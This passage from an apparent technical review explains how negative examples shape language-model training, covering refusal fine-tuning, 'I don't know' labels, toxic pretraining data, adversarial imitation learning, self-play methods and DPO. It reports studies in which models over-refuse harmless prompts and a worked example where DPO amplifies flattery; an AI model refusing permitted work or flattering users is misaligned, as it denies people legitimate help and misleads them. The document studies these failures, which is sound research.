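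Early results suggested that models could learn to refuse from few examples. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues mixed refusals into ordinary SFT data. According to the summary in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a share of about 5% was often enough for models to answer about 95% of toxic prompts safely. But this training can also make models refuse harmless prompts, a failure usually called *over-refusal*. Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to measure it, using harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones and truly harmful prompts for contrast.

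Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, deliberately produced over-refusal. They started from a version of Llama 3 8B that other developers had modified to refuse almost nothing, and trained it to refuse a set of harmful requests. They had GPT-4o write a harmless version of each request, removing only the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. Before training, the model refused 3.63% of the harmless versions. After SFT on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When refusals made up a fifth of the weight in the loss and harmless prompts the rest, it still refused 71%.

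So the choice of harmless prompts for the mixture matters. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 generic instructions from the public Alpaca dataset with 248 prompts built from the harmless twins.

| Test | Before SFT | Refusals plus 22,000 generic prompts | Refusals plus 248 matched prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database (SQL) tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
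| General chat prompts refused | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| Harmless counterparts of harmful requests refused | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Harmful requests not refused (SorryBench) | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |

The matched prompts are controlled contrasts on the prompt side, since a harmful request and its harmless twin differ in little but the harm. Xue and colleagues also tried looser matches. Refusals of general chat prompts rose from 21% to 55% when the harmless prompts dropped one detail of the twin, and to 60% when they dropped several. This gradual rise is good evidence that close matching keeps these refusals down.

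After the fix, the model was slightly less safe, letting through about 8% of harmful requests instead of 1%. The fix was also only partial. Xue and colleagues write that matched prompts bring refusals below their starting level, but none of the refusal rates in the SFT results fell below it, and the model still refused more than half of the harmless counterparts. They counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which misses subtler refusals.

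The 96% refusal rate on maths problems is odd, because a sum about apples looks nothing like a question about burglary. The model has learned something broader than refusing prompts that resemble harmful ones. Perhaps it learned to refuse whatever didn't resemble the generic prompts. The effects should be milder if a developer starts from an ordinary model that already has some ability to tell when to refuse.

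Other evidence is less clear. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced 2.5% of the answers in an SFT dataset with safety refusals, without changing the prompts. The trained model's score on XSTest, where higher is better, fell from 0.516 to as low as 0.252, which they interpret as over-refusal. But the score also fell to as low as 0.252 when they rewrote answers to encourage compliance instead. The score presumably combines errors on harmless prompts with errors on harmful ones.

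Examples of over-refusal are also scarce, and *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) attributes the high refusal rates that remain after training-based fixes to this scarcity. The twins could be an easy way to make more examples, because each harmful prompt in a dataset can be used to create one.

### Demonstrations that always answer

Most demonstrations answer the question. If every demonstration in a dataset does, "I don't know" is never the target, so it is an implicit negative on every prompt, including those where it would be the best reply.

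*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) compared two ways of fine-tuning a model on factual questions. Before fine-tuning, the model could answer half of the questions at least some of the time and could not answer the other half. One version of the dataset gave the correct answer to every question. The other used "I don't know" for the questions the model could not answer. The model trained on the first version answered every test question, with an accuracy of 43.0%. The model trained on the second answered 58.7% of the test questions, with an accuracy of 61.8% on those.

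Per 100 test questions, that works out as follows.

| Demonstrations | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| "I don't know" where the model lacked the answer | 36 | 22 | 41 |

Relabelling removed more than half of the wrong answers and about seven right ones. Longer training widened the gap. The always-answer model's accuracy dropped to 38.8%, while the other model's stayed at 61.8% on the questions it answered. All the answers in the always-answer dataset were true, but the model learned to give answers it had no basis for because the demonstrations showed this behaviour on half of the training questions. The experiment used a single model and short factual questions.

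Which training questions are labeled "I don't know" affects when the model gives that answer. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B on trivia questions, assigning these labels either to questions the model found unfamiliar or to the same number of questions regardless of familiarity. The model said "I don't know" more often as questions became less familiar when the labels had been targeted, but its rate did not depend on familiarity when they hadn't.

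Kang and colleagues explain this with the idea of a blind guess. When a model can't work out the answer to a training question, it can still lower its loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. In a multiple-choice version of the experiment, the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were half B and half C, and the model's predictions on unfamiliar test questions moved towards the same split. By the same logic, if the unfamiliar training examples all have confident, specific answers, the model's blind guess is also confident and specific.

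A few such labels can change a model's behavior. When Luo and colleagues rewrote 2.5% of the answers in an SFT dataset as admissions of ignorance, four different models became more likely to decline questions that have no known answer. Rewriting the same answers in the opposite direction made the models less likely to decline. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, so the content of the demonstrations mattered more than their weight in training.

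Demonstrations of "I don't know" have the same weakness as demonstrations of refusal. According to *KARL* (2026), models trained this way decline harmless questions, and the habit carries over poorly to new subjects. The labels also have to fit a particular model, because a question that one model can't answer may be easy for another. A dataset of human-written answers shared by many developers therefore can't have the right labels for all their models.

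A model may also make up an answer when it recognizes that it lacks the information it needs. *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) describes questions with a missing premise, such as one that asks for the cost of a phone call without giving the initial rate. The reasoning model Qwen3-4B often noted in its reasoning that information was missing, but in more than two out of five such cases it made up an answer anyway. Further training on just one unlabelled example taught it to abstain. This suggests the model could already detect the gap and only had to learn that declining was acceptable, although the result does not show which part of its earlier training had taught it otherwise.

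### Bad text in pretraining

Before fine-tuning, language models go through *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict an enormous amount of text. The loss is the same as in SFT, so every document counts as a positive example, including abusive ones. Developers can filter those out, but a model trained on little abusive text may have a poor internal representation of abuse, which would make abuse harder to suppress in later training.

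Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by pretraining a series of small models, each with about a billion parameters. They gave every model the same amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a forum known for abusive content, varying the posts' share of the total from 0% to 25%. They trained two models at each level, then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was *steering*, which finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activity away from it while the model writes. An automatic rater scored the outputs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more toxic text.

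| Treatment after pretraining | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| SFT | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 |

Without treatment, the 4chan posts made the model more toxic. But after every treatment in the table, the model trained on them was less toxic than the one trained without them. The benefit under steering peaked at around 10% and shrank beyond that.

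The most striking number, 2.63, is the least useful because strong steering made that model much worse at predicting ordinary text. On average, the model gave the correct next token only about half the probability it had before. Weak steering is a fairer test because it barely reduced the 4chan model's ability to predict text, yet still made it less toxic than strong steering made the clean model.

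SFT gained almost nothing from the bad text, while DPO gained a lot. One would expect this if what a model has learned about toxicity helps mainly when the training method can mark toxicity as something to avoid. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two methods used different datasets.

*Safety Pretraining* (2025) found a similar effect in models with 1.7 billion parameters. It measured how often harmful requests succeeded after the models had gone through safety training and then harmless fine-tuning on maths. Pretraining on only the safest text raised this rate from 38.8% to 43.8%. Adding unsafe text that another model had rewritten in an educational style lowered it to 33.6%, and adding examples of refusals and moral lessons lowered it to 20.0%. Text that presents bad behaviour together with a judgement on it may therefore teach a model what abuse is better than raw abuse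 does, because it supplies both the negative and its label. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved behaviour more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones.

The main objection is that these results may not extend beyond behaviour and tone. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering out text related to biological weapons produced models that lacked the knowledge and were hard to retrain. Its explanation is that a model may need to understand toxicity to avoid it, but cannot use a precise piece of knowledge it lacks.

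In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) showed that filtering can make refusals easier to teach. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed medical tokens from the pretraining text of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. They then trained the largest models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The token-filtered model refused new medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing other questions notably more often. A model trained with whole documents removed instead of single tokens refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

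Rathi and Radford reconcile this with the toxicity results by considering what the model has to distinguish. After token filtering, medical words are unfamiliar, and a model can learn to refuse whatever is unfamiliar. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words in a toxic context, so filtering it doesn't make the words unfamiliar. Relying on unfamiliarity limited the medical models, which struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease and could not have learned to refuse one and discuss the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

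## Using the learner's own outputs as the negatives

SFT lowers the probability of every continuation except the demonstrated one, including many that the model would rarely write. Other methods let the learner act first and use its outputs as the negative examples. While the learner is still bad at the task, these negatives are its actual mistakes.

### A classifier that supplies the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed the best-known method of this kind, usually called GAIL. The learner has recordings of an expert at work. It cannot ask the expert for more, and nobody gives it a reward. Training repeats three steps:

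1. The learner acts, and the training program records the situations it meets and what it does in them.
2. A *classifier*, here a neural network that outputs a number D between 0 and 1, learns to give the demonstrations a high D and the learner's behaviour a low one.
3. The learner takes a step of reinforcement learning with a reward that rises with D, so that it does more of what the classifier mistakes for the expert's work.

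Suppose the classifier sees equally many examples from each side, and a particular output has probability p_demo in the demonstrations and p_learner in the learner's behaviour. Training the classifier maximises p_demo × log D + p_learner × log(1 − D), which is greatest when p_demo / D equals p_learner / (1 − D). Solving for D gives the best possible classifier, in the form that *Robust Imitation Learning against Variations in Environment Dynamics* (2022) uses:

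> D = p_demo / (p_demo + p_learner)

If an output has a probability of 0.2 in the demonstrations and 0.05 in the learner's behaviour, D is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05) = 0.8. With the common reward −log(1 − D), the learner gets 1.61 for that output and starts to produce it more often. Once the learner's probability also reaches 0.2, D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. If the learner overshoots to 0.3, D drops to 0.4 and the reward to 0.51. When the learner matches the demonstrations everywhere, D is 0.5 for every output, so all behaviour gets the same reward and learning stops. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) still builds its derivations on this result.

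In nine simulated control tasks, GAIL did well with few demonstrations. On a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size Ho and Ermon tried, while behavioural cloning, the robotics counterpart of SFT, never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance. On one task, a simple reaching arm, cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL. GAIL also needs a lot of interaction with the environment during training, about as much as it took to train the expert from the true reward.

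The formula gives D = 0 to anything that never occurs in the demonstrations, however good it is. Ho and Ermon point out that a learner that matched a finite set of demonstrations exactly would have to avoid everything absent from them, merely because the data were limited. In practice the classifier is a neural network that generalises, so behaviour similar to the expert's also scores well, but the network can generalise from the wrong features.

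### When the classifier learns the wrong difference

The classifier can use anything that separates the two sets of recordings, such as the background or the camera angle. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) explain in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* why this problem gets worse during training. At first, the classifier can identify the learner by its clumsy behavior. As the learner improves, that difference shrinks, and the classifier has to rely more on irrelevant ones.

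The researchers tested this with simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. An attempt scored one point for every time step in which the task was solved, up to 200, and these points were used only for evaluation. An improved version of GAIL scored about 165 when the task was to lift a red cube, but only about 30 after the researchers added irrelevant blue and green blocks. The classifier had memorised where the blocks lay at the start of all 100 demonstrations, which let it identify every one of them, but it classified 25 new demonstrations as the learner's work.

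To check the cause, Żołna and colleagues started the learner's attempts from the same block positions as the demonstrations, so that the positions no longer distinguished the two. The learner then did much better. In another test, the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations, and performance dropped again, even though training randomly varied the images' brightness and contrast.

Their remedy uses the first ten frames of every recording. Almost nothing relevant to the task has happened by then, so any feature that separates the expert's early frames from the learner's must be irrelevant. Whenever the classifier tells these frames apart, training pushes it to ignore the difference. This reverses a controlled contrast, because the examples are chosen to differ only in ways that should not count. The remedy raised the score with the extra blocks present to about 180.

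The remedy was not enough by itself, since the score was only about 10 without the random image changes. It also can't remove an irrelevant difference that first appears later in an attempt, when the early frames no longer help. A later paper, *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023), warns that a learner misled in this way may converge on behaviour with no meaningful relation to the task.

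### Good behaviour labelled as bad

GAIL counts all of the learner's behaviour as negative, including its successes. Once the learner starts to succeed, even a classifier that looks only at the task is therefore trained to reject what the learner should be doing. Żołna and colleagues reduced this problem by ending attempts early, which kept most successes out of the negative examples.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, instead treat the demonstrations as successes and the learner's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, like the medical records in which a patient without a diagnosis may or may not be healthy. The classifier then has to separate success from failure, rather than expert from learner.

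Nobody has marked the failures, but their average loss can still be estimated. If a share η (eta) of the learner's behaviour is successful, the unlabelled data consist of η successes and 1 − η failures. The demonstrations show what loss the successes would contribute, and subtracting that contribution leaves the failures. The quantity to minimise, called the risk, is

> risk = η × L⁺(demonstrations) + [ L⁻(learner) − η × L⁻(demonstrations) ]

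L⁺ is the average loss when the right label is "success", and L⁻ is the average loss when the right label is "failure". η is the *class prior*, which someone has to supply.

Suppose half of the learner's attempts succeed, and a good classifier gives every success a D of 0.9 and every failure a D of 0.1. Under the label "failure", a success has a loss of −log 0.1 = 2.30 and a failure has a loss of −log 0.9 = 0.11, so the average loss on the learner's attempts is 1.20. GAIL includes this whole amount in the classifier's loss, and nearly all of it is a penalty for recognising the learner's successes. The classifier can reduce it only by distinguishing those successes from the expert's. The corrected formula subtracts 0.5 × 2.30 = 1.15, leaving 0.05, the true contribution of the failures.

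If only a tenth of the attempts had succeeded but η were still 0.5, the bracket would be −0.83, and a real loss can't be negative. A flexible neural network can also push the bracket below zero by overfitting. Xu and Denil therefore used a version that limits how far below zero the bracket can go.

The experiments compared the methods on three simulated tasks. All the methods nearly matched the expert at walking. At lifting an object, the corrected method came close to the expert and learned faster than GAIL. At stacking blocks, it fell short of the expert but beat GAIL by a wide margin. During the lifting task, GAIL's classifier recognised fewer and fewer new expert demonstrations as training went on, while the corrected classifier recognised all of them throughout. The corrected classifier also did better when the irrelevant objects in the demonstrations had different shapes from those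 around the learner, so correcting the labels seems to reduce reliance on irrelevant features too.

The class prior, η, is the weak point because it should rise as the learner improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed and found its value by trial and error. On the lifting task, 0.5 worked best. Lower values made the classifier label everything a failure, and higher values made it label everything a success. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) applied the same formula to recorded robot data and simply set η to 0.5. Choosing η by trial requires an independent way to measure success, which a team with only demonstrations may not have. η also fixes only how many of the learner's attempts count as successes, while the way the classifier generalises determines which ones do.

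### Language models that learn from their own answers

In 2024, three methods applied this idea to language models. They all treat a demonstrated answer as chosen and an answer the model wrote as rejected, then train on the pair with DPO or a nearly identical loss. No one compares the two answers. The experiments used 7-billion-parameter models far weaker than current ones, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

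| Method | What counts as negative | Filter | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | An answer from the previous round's model | None | Average on six benchmarks up from 58.14 to 63.16 |
| DITTO | Answers from the current model and from earlier versions | None | Win rate 11 points above SFT |
| SELF-CONTRAST | Several of the model's answers per prompt | Drops those most similar to the demonstration | Chat score up from 5.90 to 6.88 out of 10 |

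Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) introduced SPIN in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. They took a model already trained with SFT and had it answer 50,000 prompts from the same SFT dataset. They then trained the model to prefer the dataset's answers to its own, and the improved model wrote the negatives for the next round. According to *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), the loss is identical to DPO's, and the newly trained model replaces the reference model after each round.

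In one example, the prompt is about how people in Southampton usually commute. The dataset's answer includes a disclaimer about having no current data and gives buses as the traditional choice. The model's own answer gave made-up percentages for cars, public transport, bikes and walking. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer no longer contained percentages.

SPIN has no separate classifier, because the language model's own probabilities do that job. If training finds the best possible solution and the model can represent it, each round gives

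> p_new is proportional to p_old × (p_demo / p_old)^(1/λ)

where λ (lambda) plays the same role as β in DPO. With the earlier probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05, the ratio is 4. If λ is 1, a single round takes the model from 0.05 to 0.2. If λ is 2, it only reaches about 0.1. Once the model matches the demonstrations, the ratio is 1 and nothing changes, just as GAIL stops at D = 0.5. SPIN therefore can't take a model beyond its demonstrations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and describe the demonstrations as human data, although OpenAI's models wrote the dialogues they used.

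DITTO, introduced by Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, is for cases with fewer than ten demonstrations, such as a few emails that show how one person writes. The model first gets a short round of SFT on the demonstrations and then writes its own answers to the same prompts. In 70% of the training pairs, a demonstration ranks above an answer from the current model, and in 20% it ranks above one from an earlier version. In the remaining 10%, a later version's answer ranks above an earlier one's, on the assumption that the model keeps improving. Assuming the demonstration is better seems safer here than in SPIN, since a model's output will hardly ever sound more like a particular person than that person's own email. In a study with 16 people, DITTO's win rate was 12 points higher than that of SFT and 27.9 points higher than that of prompts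 the participants wrote themselves.

Only SELF-CONTRAST is designed to remove good answers from the negatives. In *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2024) sampled 32 or 64 answers per prompt and measured how similar each answer was to the demonstration, using an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers. For general chat, they discarded the most similar three quarters and drew up to 16 negatives from the rest. With one negative per prompt, the chat score on one dataset was 6.75, compared with 6.55 for a single round of unfiltered SPIN. Eight negatives raised the score to 6.88, and 16 brought no further gain.

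Stricter filtering left fewer good answers among the negatives, as scored by a reward model, but too strict a filter made the trained model worse. Liu and colleagues explain that the answers least like the demonstration are often off topic or too easy to reject. As with single tokens, similarity is a poor guide to correctness. A polite answer telling the warfarin patient that ibuprofen is fine shares most of its words with the good answer, so the filter could well discard it and keep a correct answer in a different style as a negative.

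### How much the self-written negatives add

Pan and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, training against the model's own answers is nearly the same as SFT. The chosen answers are fixed, and each rejected answer is a fresh sample from the current model. For every pair, DPO raises the log probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, both with the weight

> β × sigmoid( score(rejected) − score(chosen) )

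where an answer's score is β log(π / π_ref), as before. If β is small, the scores stay close to zero and the sigmoid close to one half, so all pairs have about the same weight. The effects of the rejected answers then cancel out on average.

The question about the capital of France shows why. Lowering the log probability of a sampled token reverses the pushes that SFT would give. The model samples "It" 30% of the time, and each time its logit goes down by 0.7. In the other 70% of cases its logit goes up by 0.3. The average is −0.21 + 0.21 = 0, and the same holds for "Paris" and "Lyon". What remains is the push from the demonstrations:

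> gradient of DPO loss ≈ β/2 × gradient of ( SFT loss + β/2 × drift from the reference model )

Nobody judged the rejected answers. The model sampled them from its own distribution, so they add no information about quality beyond what the demonstrations already provided.

The proof replaces the sigmoid with a straight line and assumes that the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt are independent. Pan and colleagues note that developers often set β between 0.03 and 0.1, which the paper considers small enough for the straight line to be a good approximation. The approximation may fail for long answers, whose log probabilities add up over hundreds of tokens. If the two log ratios differ by 20 in favour of the chosen answer and β is 0.1, the sigmoid is 0.12 instead of 0.5. Unlike SFT, DPO then gives little weight to pairs the model already separates well.

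They tested the prediction on an 8-billion-parameter model, using the best of five answers to each prompt as the chosen answer. The main measure was length-controlled AlpacaEval, which is how often an automatic judge prefers the model's answers to a baseline's, corrected for length.

| Training | UltraFeedback prompts | Open Assistant 2 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.7 | 12.7 |
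| SFT on the chosen answers | 35.8 | 18.7 |
| DPO with fresh rejected answers | 37.6 | 19.0 |

On UltraFeedback, SFT alone achieved 93% of the improvement. DPO was slightly ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across five benchmarks and both datasets, so the negatives may have helped a little. But the SFT and DPO runs used different learning rates, and the results have no margins of error.

This seems to conflict with SPIN, where the benchmark average rose by five points while further SFT on the same data added less than one. But the two experiments started from different situations. Pan and colleagues ran SFT on good answers that the model had not yet trained on, whereas SPIN's model had already learned from its demonstrations. SPIN's negatives are fresh only at the start of each round, when the model equals its reference, the sigmoid is one half, and the average gradient is the SFT gradient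 scaled by a constant. After that, the model changes but the negatives don't, so their effects no longer cancel on average.

SPIN's gains were also smaller when other researchers tested it. When Liu and colleagues ran one round on 16,000 prompts, the average on six benchmarks rose by 0.4 points, from 58.7 to 59.1, compared with a rise of 2.66 points in the first round of the original experiment. They used fewer prompts and a different optimiser, which may explain part of the gap. When Shaikh and colleagues ran tests with few demonstrations, DITTO beat SFT by 11 points and SPIN by 20.2, which implies that SPIN did worse than plain SFT. DITTO's advantage does not contradict the theorem, because almost a third of its pairs involve answers from earlier versions of the model.

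Filtering also breaks the cancellation, but for a more useful reason. Suppose a filter correctly treats both "Paris" and "It" as acceptable and lets only "Lyon" through as a negative. Adding the pushes from the chosen and the rejected token gives +1 for "Paris", −1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "It". Unlike SFT, training would then not push against the harmless alternative. But this requires judging the answers, as in datasets where one model writes both answers and a judge ranks them.

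## Preference pairs teach the difference between chosen and rejected

When a judge ranks two answers, the lower-ranked one becomes a labelled negative. Reward models and DPO learn from the difference between the two, so training does not correct a fault that both answers share, however serious.

### Faults in both answers

In a reward model that scores answers with a weighted sum, like the one for politeness, accuracy and length, whatever both answers share drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula. If f(y) is the list of an answer's features and w is the list of weights, one step of gradient descent changes the weights by

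> change in w = step size × (1 − P) × ( f(chosen) − f(rejected) )

P is the probability the reward model currently assigns to the judge's choice. It affects only the size of the step, which shrinks as the model gets better at predicting the label. The difference in features determines the direction.

Two answers to the warfarin patient could both recommend twice the safe dose of paracetamol, one politely and one rudely. With politeness and overdosing as the two features, the polite answer is (1, 1), the rude one is (0, 1), and the difference is (1, 0). If the polite answer is the chosen one, training raises the weight on politeness and leaves the weight on overdosing unchanged, however many such pairs the dataset has.

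In DPO, if both answers open with the same sentence, that sentence adds the same amount to both log probabilities and drops out of the loss. Words the answers share after they first differ don't cancel exactly, because the model predicts each word from all the text before it, and that text is no longer the same in both answers.

Cancelling what the two answers share can also help. SFT on the polite answer would teach the model to recommend an overdose as well as to be polite, whereas the pair gives it no reason to learn the dangerous advice that both answers contain. Geng, Ivison and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple classifier in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. Two teachers, one more accurate than the other, label each example 0 or 1, and a student learns to prefer the better teacher's label. The gradient is zero when the teachers agree, so the mistakes they share have no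 effect. When they disagree, the better teacher is right more often, so the student can improve even if it already outperforms both.

The proof requires that the teachers' remaining errors are not too closely aligned with the student's, and that training stops before the student learns those errors. Randomly drawn teachers almost always meet the first condition when the classifier has many features. Language models trained on much the same text are not randomly drawn, so the proof makes the effect plausible for them but does not establish it.

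### The model that DPO aims for

Few properties appear in both answers of every pair. Flattery, for example, might appear in 40% of the chosen answers and 10% of the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues derived what DPO does with such a dataset. Write p_chosen(y) for the probability that the chosen answer to a given prompt is y, and p_rejected(y) for the probability that the rejected one is. If the dataset draws the two independently, the model with the lowest possible DPO loss is

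> π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × ( p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y) )^(1/β)

Their proof uses calculus on whole distributions, but comparing two answers, A and B, gives the same result. A beats B with frequency p_chosen(A) × p_rejected(B), and B beats A with frequency p_chosen(B) × p_rejected(A). The loss on these pairs is lowest when the model's odds for A over B equal the ratio of the two frequencies:

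> e^( s(A) − s(B) ) = [ p_chosen(A) / p_rejected(A) ] / [ p_chosen(B) / p_rejected(B) ]

Here s(y) is the answer's DPO score, β log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ). If every answer's score is log( p_chosen(y) / p_rejected(y) ) plus a constant, this condition holds for all pairs of answers. Solving for π(y) then gives the formula.

The result does not depend on the Bradley-Terry assumption that each answer has a fixed worth that explains people's choices. DPO's loss takes its form from the Bradley-Terry formula, and training in effect uses log( p_chosen / p_rejected ) as the reward, whatever produced the two sets of answers. The labels could come from careful experts or from a script that marks every answer from one model as chosen and every answer from another as rejected.

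Independence is the harder assumption to satisfy. It is reasonable for that script because each model writes without seeing the other's answer. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a setup in which both answers come from the same distribution and a judge picks one. The chosen and rejected answers are then not independent, because an answer that beats a strong rival is probably strong itself. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO still has a single best solution for general preferences and sampling methods, but that solution usually has no explicit formula.

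### Three kinds of answer

An invented example shows how much the rejected answers can matter. Suppose each answer is either plain and correct, flattering, or wrong. The reference model's answers are 50% plain, 20% flattering and 30% wrong. The chosen answers are 50% plain, 40% flattering and 10% wrong, and β is 1. Only the proportions of the rejected answers vary.

| Rejected answers (plain / flattering / wrong) | Plain after DPO | Flattering after DPO | Wrong after DPO |
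|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 49.5% | 47.5% | 3.0% |
| 50% / 20% / 30% (same as the reference model) | 50.0% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% / 70% / 10% | 75.1% | 6.9% | 18.0% |

In the first row, the judges mostly rejected wrong answers, and errors nearly disappear. But flattering answers are four times as common among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones, so flattery rises from 20% to about 48%, which is higher than its share of the chosen answers. In the last row, the judges mostly rejected flattery, and it falls to about 7%, even though 40% of the chosen answers flatter. Wrong answers make up 18%, because they are equally common among chosen and rejected answers and decline only as plain answers take their place.

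The middle row describes SPIN, where the model's own answers are the negatives. The result is exactly the distribution of the chosen answers.

A lower β magnifies every difference. At β = 0.5, the formula squares the ratios, and flattery in the first row reaches 70%. At β = 0.1, a common setting, it raises them to the tenth power, and flattery exceeds 99.9%. Real training usually stops well short of this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of change better than its size.

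In principle, a developer could steer a model through the rejected answers alone. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) considers the case where the chosen answers come from the reference model and so contain nothing new. For any target distribution and any β, exactly one distribution of rejected answers then leads to the target. Finding it would require knowing the probability of every answer under the target, so this is not a practical method.

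### Three headings over two

Geng and colleagues tested the effect of a difference in the number of bold headings in an answer, which a program can count. They added a request for bold sections to prompts from a public dataset. Llama 3.2 3B then answered each prompt several times, with instructions to include exactly two headings, exactly three, and so on, and a program checked the counts. The researchers trained the same model on 16,384 of these examples and counted the headings in its answers to new prompts.

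| Training | Average number of headings |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 9 headings | 24.6 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| SFT on answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, preferring 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, preferring 3 headings to 3 | 6.1 |

SFT and DPO can both train on answers with three headings, but they move the average number of headings in opposite directions. SFT trains the model toward three headings, which lowers the average. DPO raises it to 81 when the rejected answers have two headings, and in the published example nearly every word is a heading. When the rejected answers also have three headings, the average hardly changes.

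The pairs are controlled contrasts, since one model wrote both answers under instructions that differed only in a number. But no rejected answer had more than three headings, so nothing in the data showed that 81 headings were too many. Both answers in every pair were also readable, so no pair trained against unreadable answers. To set a limit, a developer would presumably need some pairs in which the answer with more headings is rejected.

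Both DPO and SFT can overshoot, as when SFT on nine headings led to 24.6. The direction of change followed the order of the labels, which is evidence that the model learned from the difference, but this evidence comes from one small model and one very simple feature. The same paper reports gains on ordinary benchmarks from pairs written by two weak models, where the differences are much harder to describe.

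### When both answers become less likely

An answer that appears in neither the chosen nor the rejected set has a ratio of zero over zero, so the formula does not determine its probability. Pan and colleagues also prove that a training step leaves such an answer's probability unchanged, but their proof assumes that the model can adjust each answer's probability separately. In a real network, the probabilities of all answers depend on the same parameters and must add up to one.

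The DPO loss falls when the ratio of the chosen answer's probability to the rejected answer's rises, so both answers can become less likely during training. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report this. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name *likelihood displacement* to cases where the chosen answers lose probability while the loss falls. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to equally good answers, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

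To show that this can happen in the simplest possible setting, they trained models on a single prompt with one-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. After SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO, repeating each experiment with ten different prompts. The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs.

| Model | Preferred token | Rejected token | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
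|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Gemma 2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |
| OLMo 1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another spelling of "No"; "Yes" |

The probability moved harmlessly to other spellings of the preferred token when the two tokens had opposite meanings, but much of it often went to the opposite answer when their meanings were similar. For example, training a model to output "No" rather than "Never" made it output "Yes".

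The cause is how a language model computes its logits. It stores a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and gets the token's logit by multiplying that vector with the *hidden state*, a vector that represents the text so far. A change to the hidden state affects every logit at once, so DPO cannot simply raise "No", lower "Never" and leave "Yes" alone. Razin and colleagues show that training moves the hidden state in the direction of the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never", and that the more closely another token's vector aligns with that difference, the more that token gains.

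In an invented example, each word has a vector of two numbers, the first for how negative the word is and the second for how mild it is. If "No" is (2, 1) and "Never" is (3, 0), then "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), which means less negative and milder. One step of size 1 changes the hidden state as follows.

| Token | Vector | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
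| No (preferred) | (2, 1) | −1 | 85% | 24% |
| Never (rejected) | (3, 0) | −3 | 10% | 0.4% |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 | 5% | 76% |

The step lowers the loss because it makes "No" 63 times as likely as "Never", up from 8.5 times. But "Yes" gains the most, because it fits the direction "less negative" better than "No" does. In a real model, the vectors are much longer and change during training, but Razin and colleagues found that the difference between two similar tokens often has little to do with the meaning of the preferred one.

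### Refusals that train a model to comply

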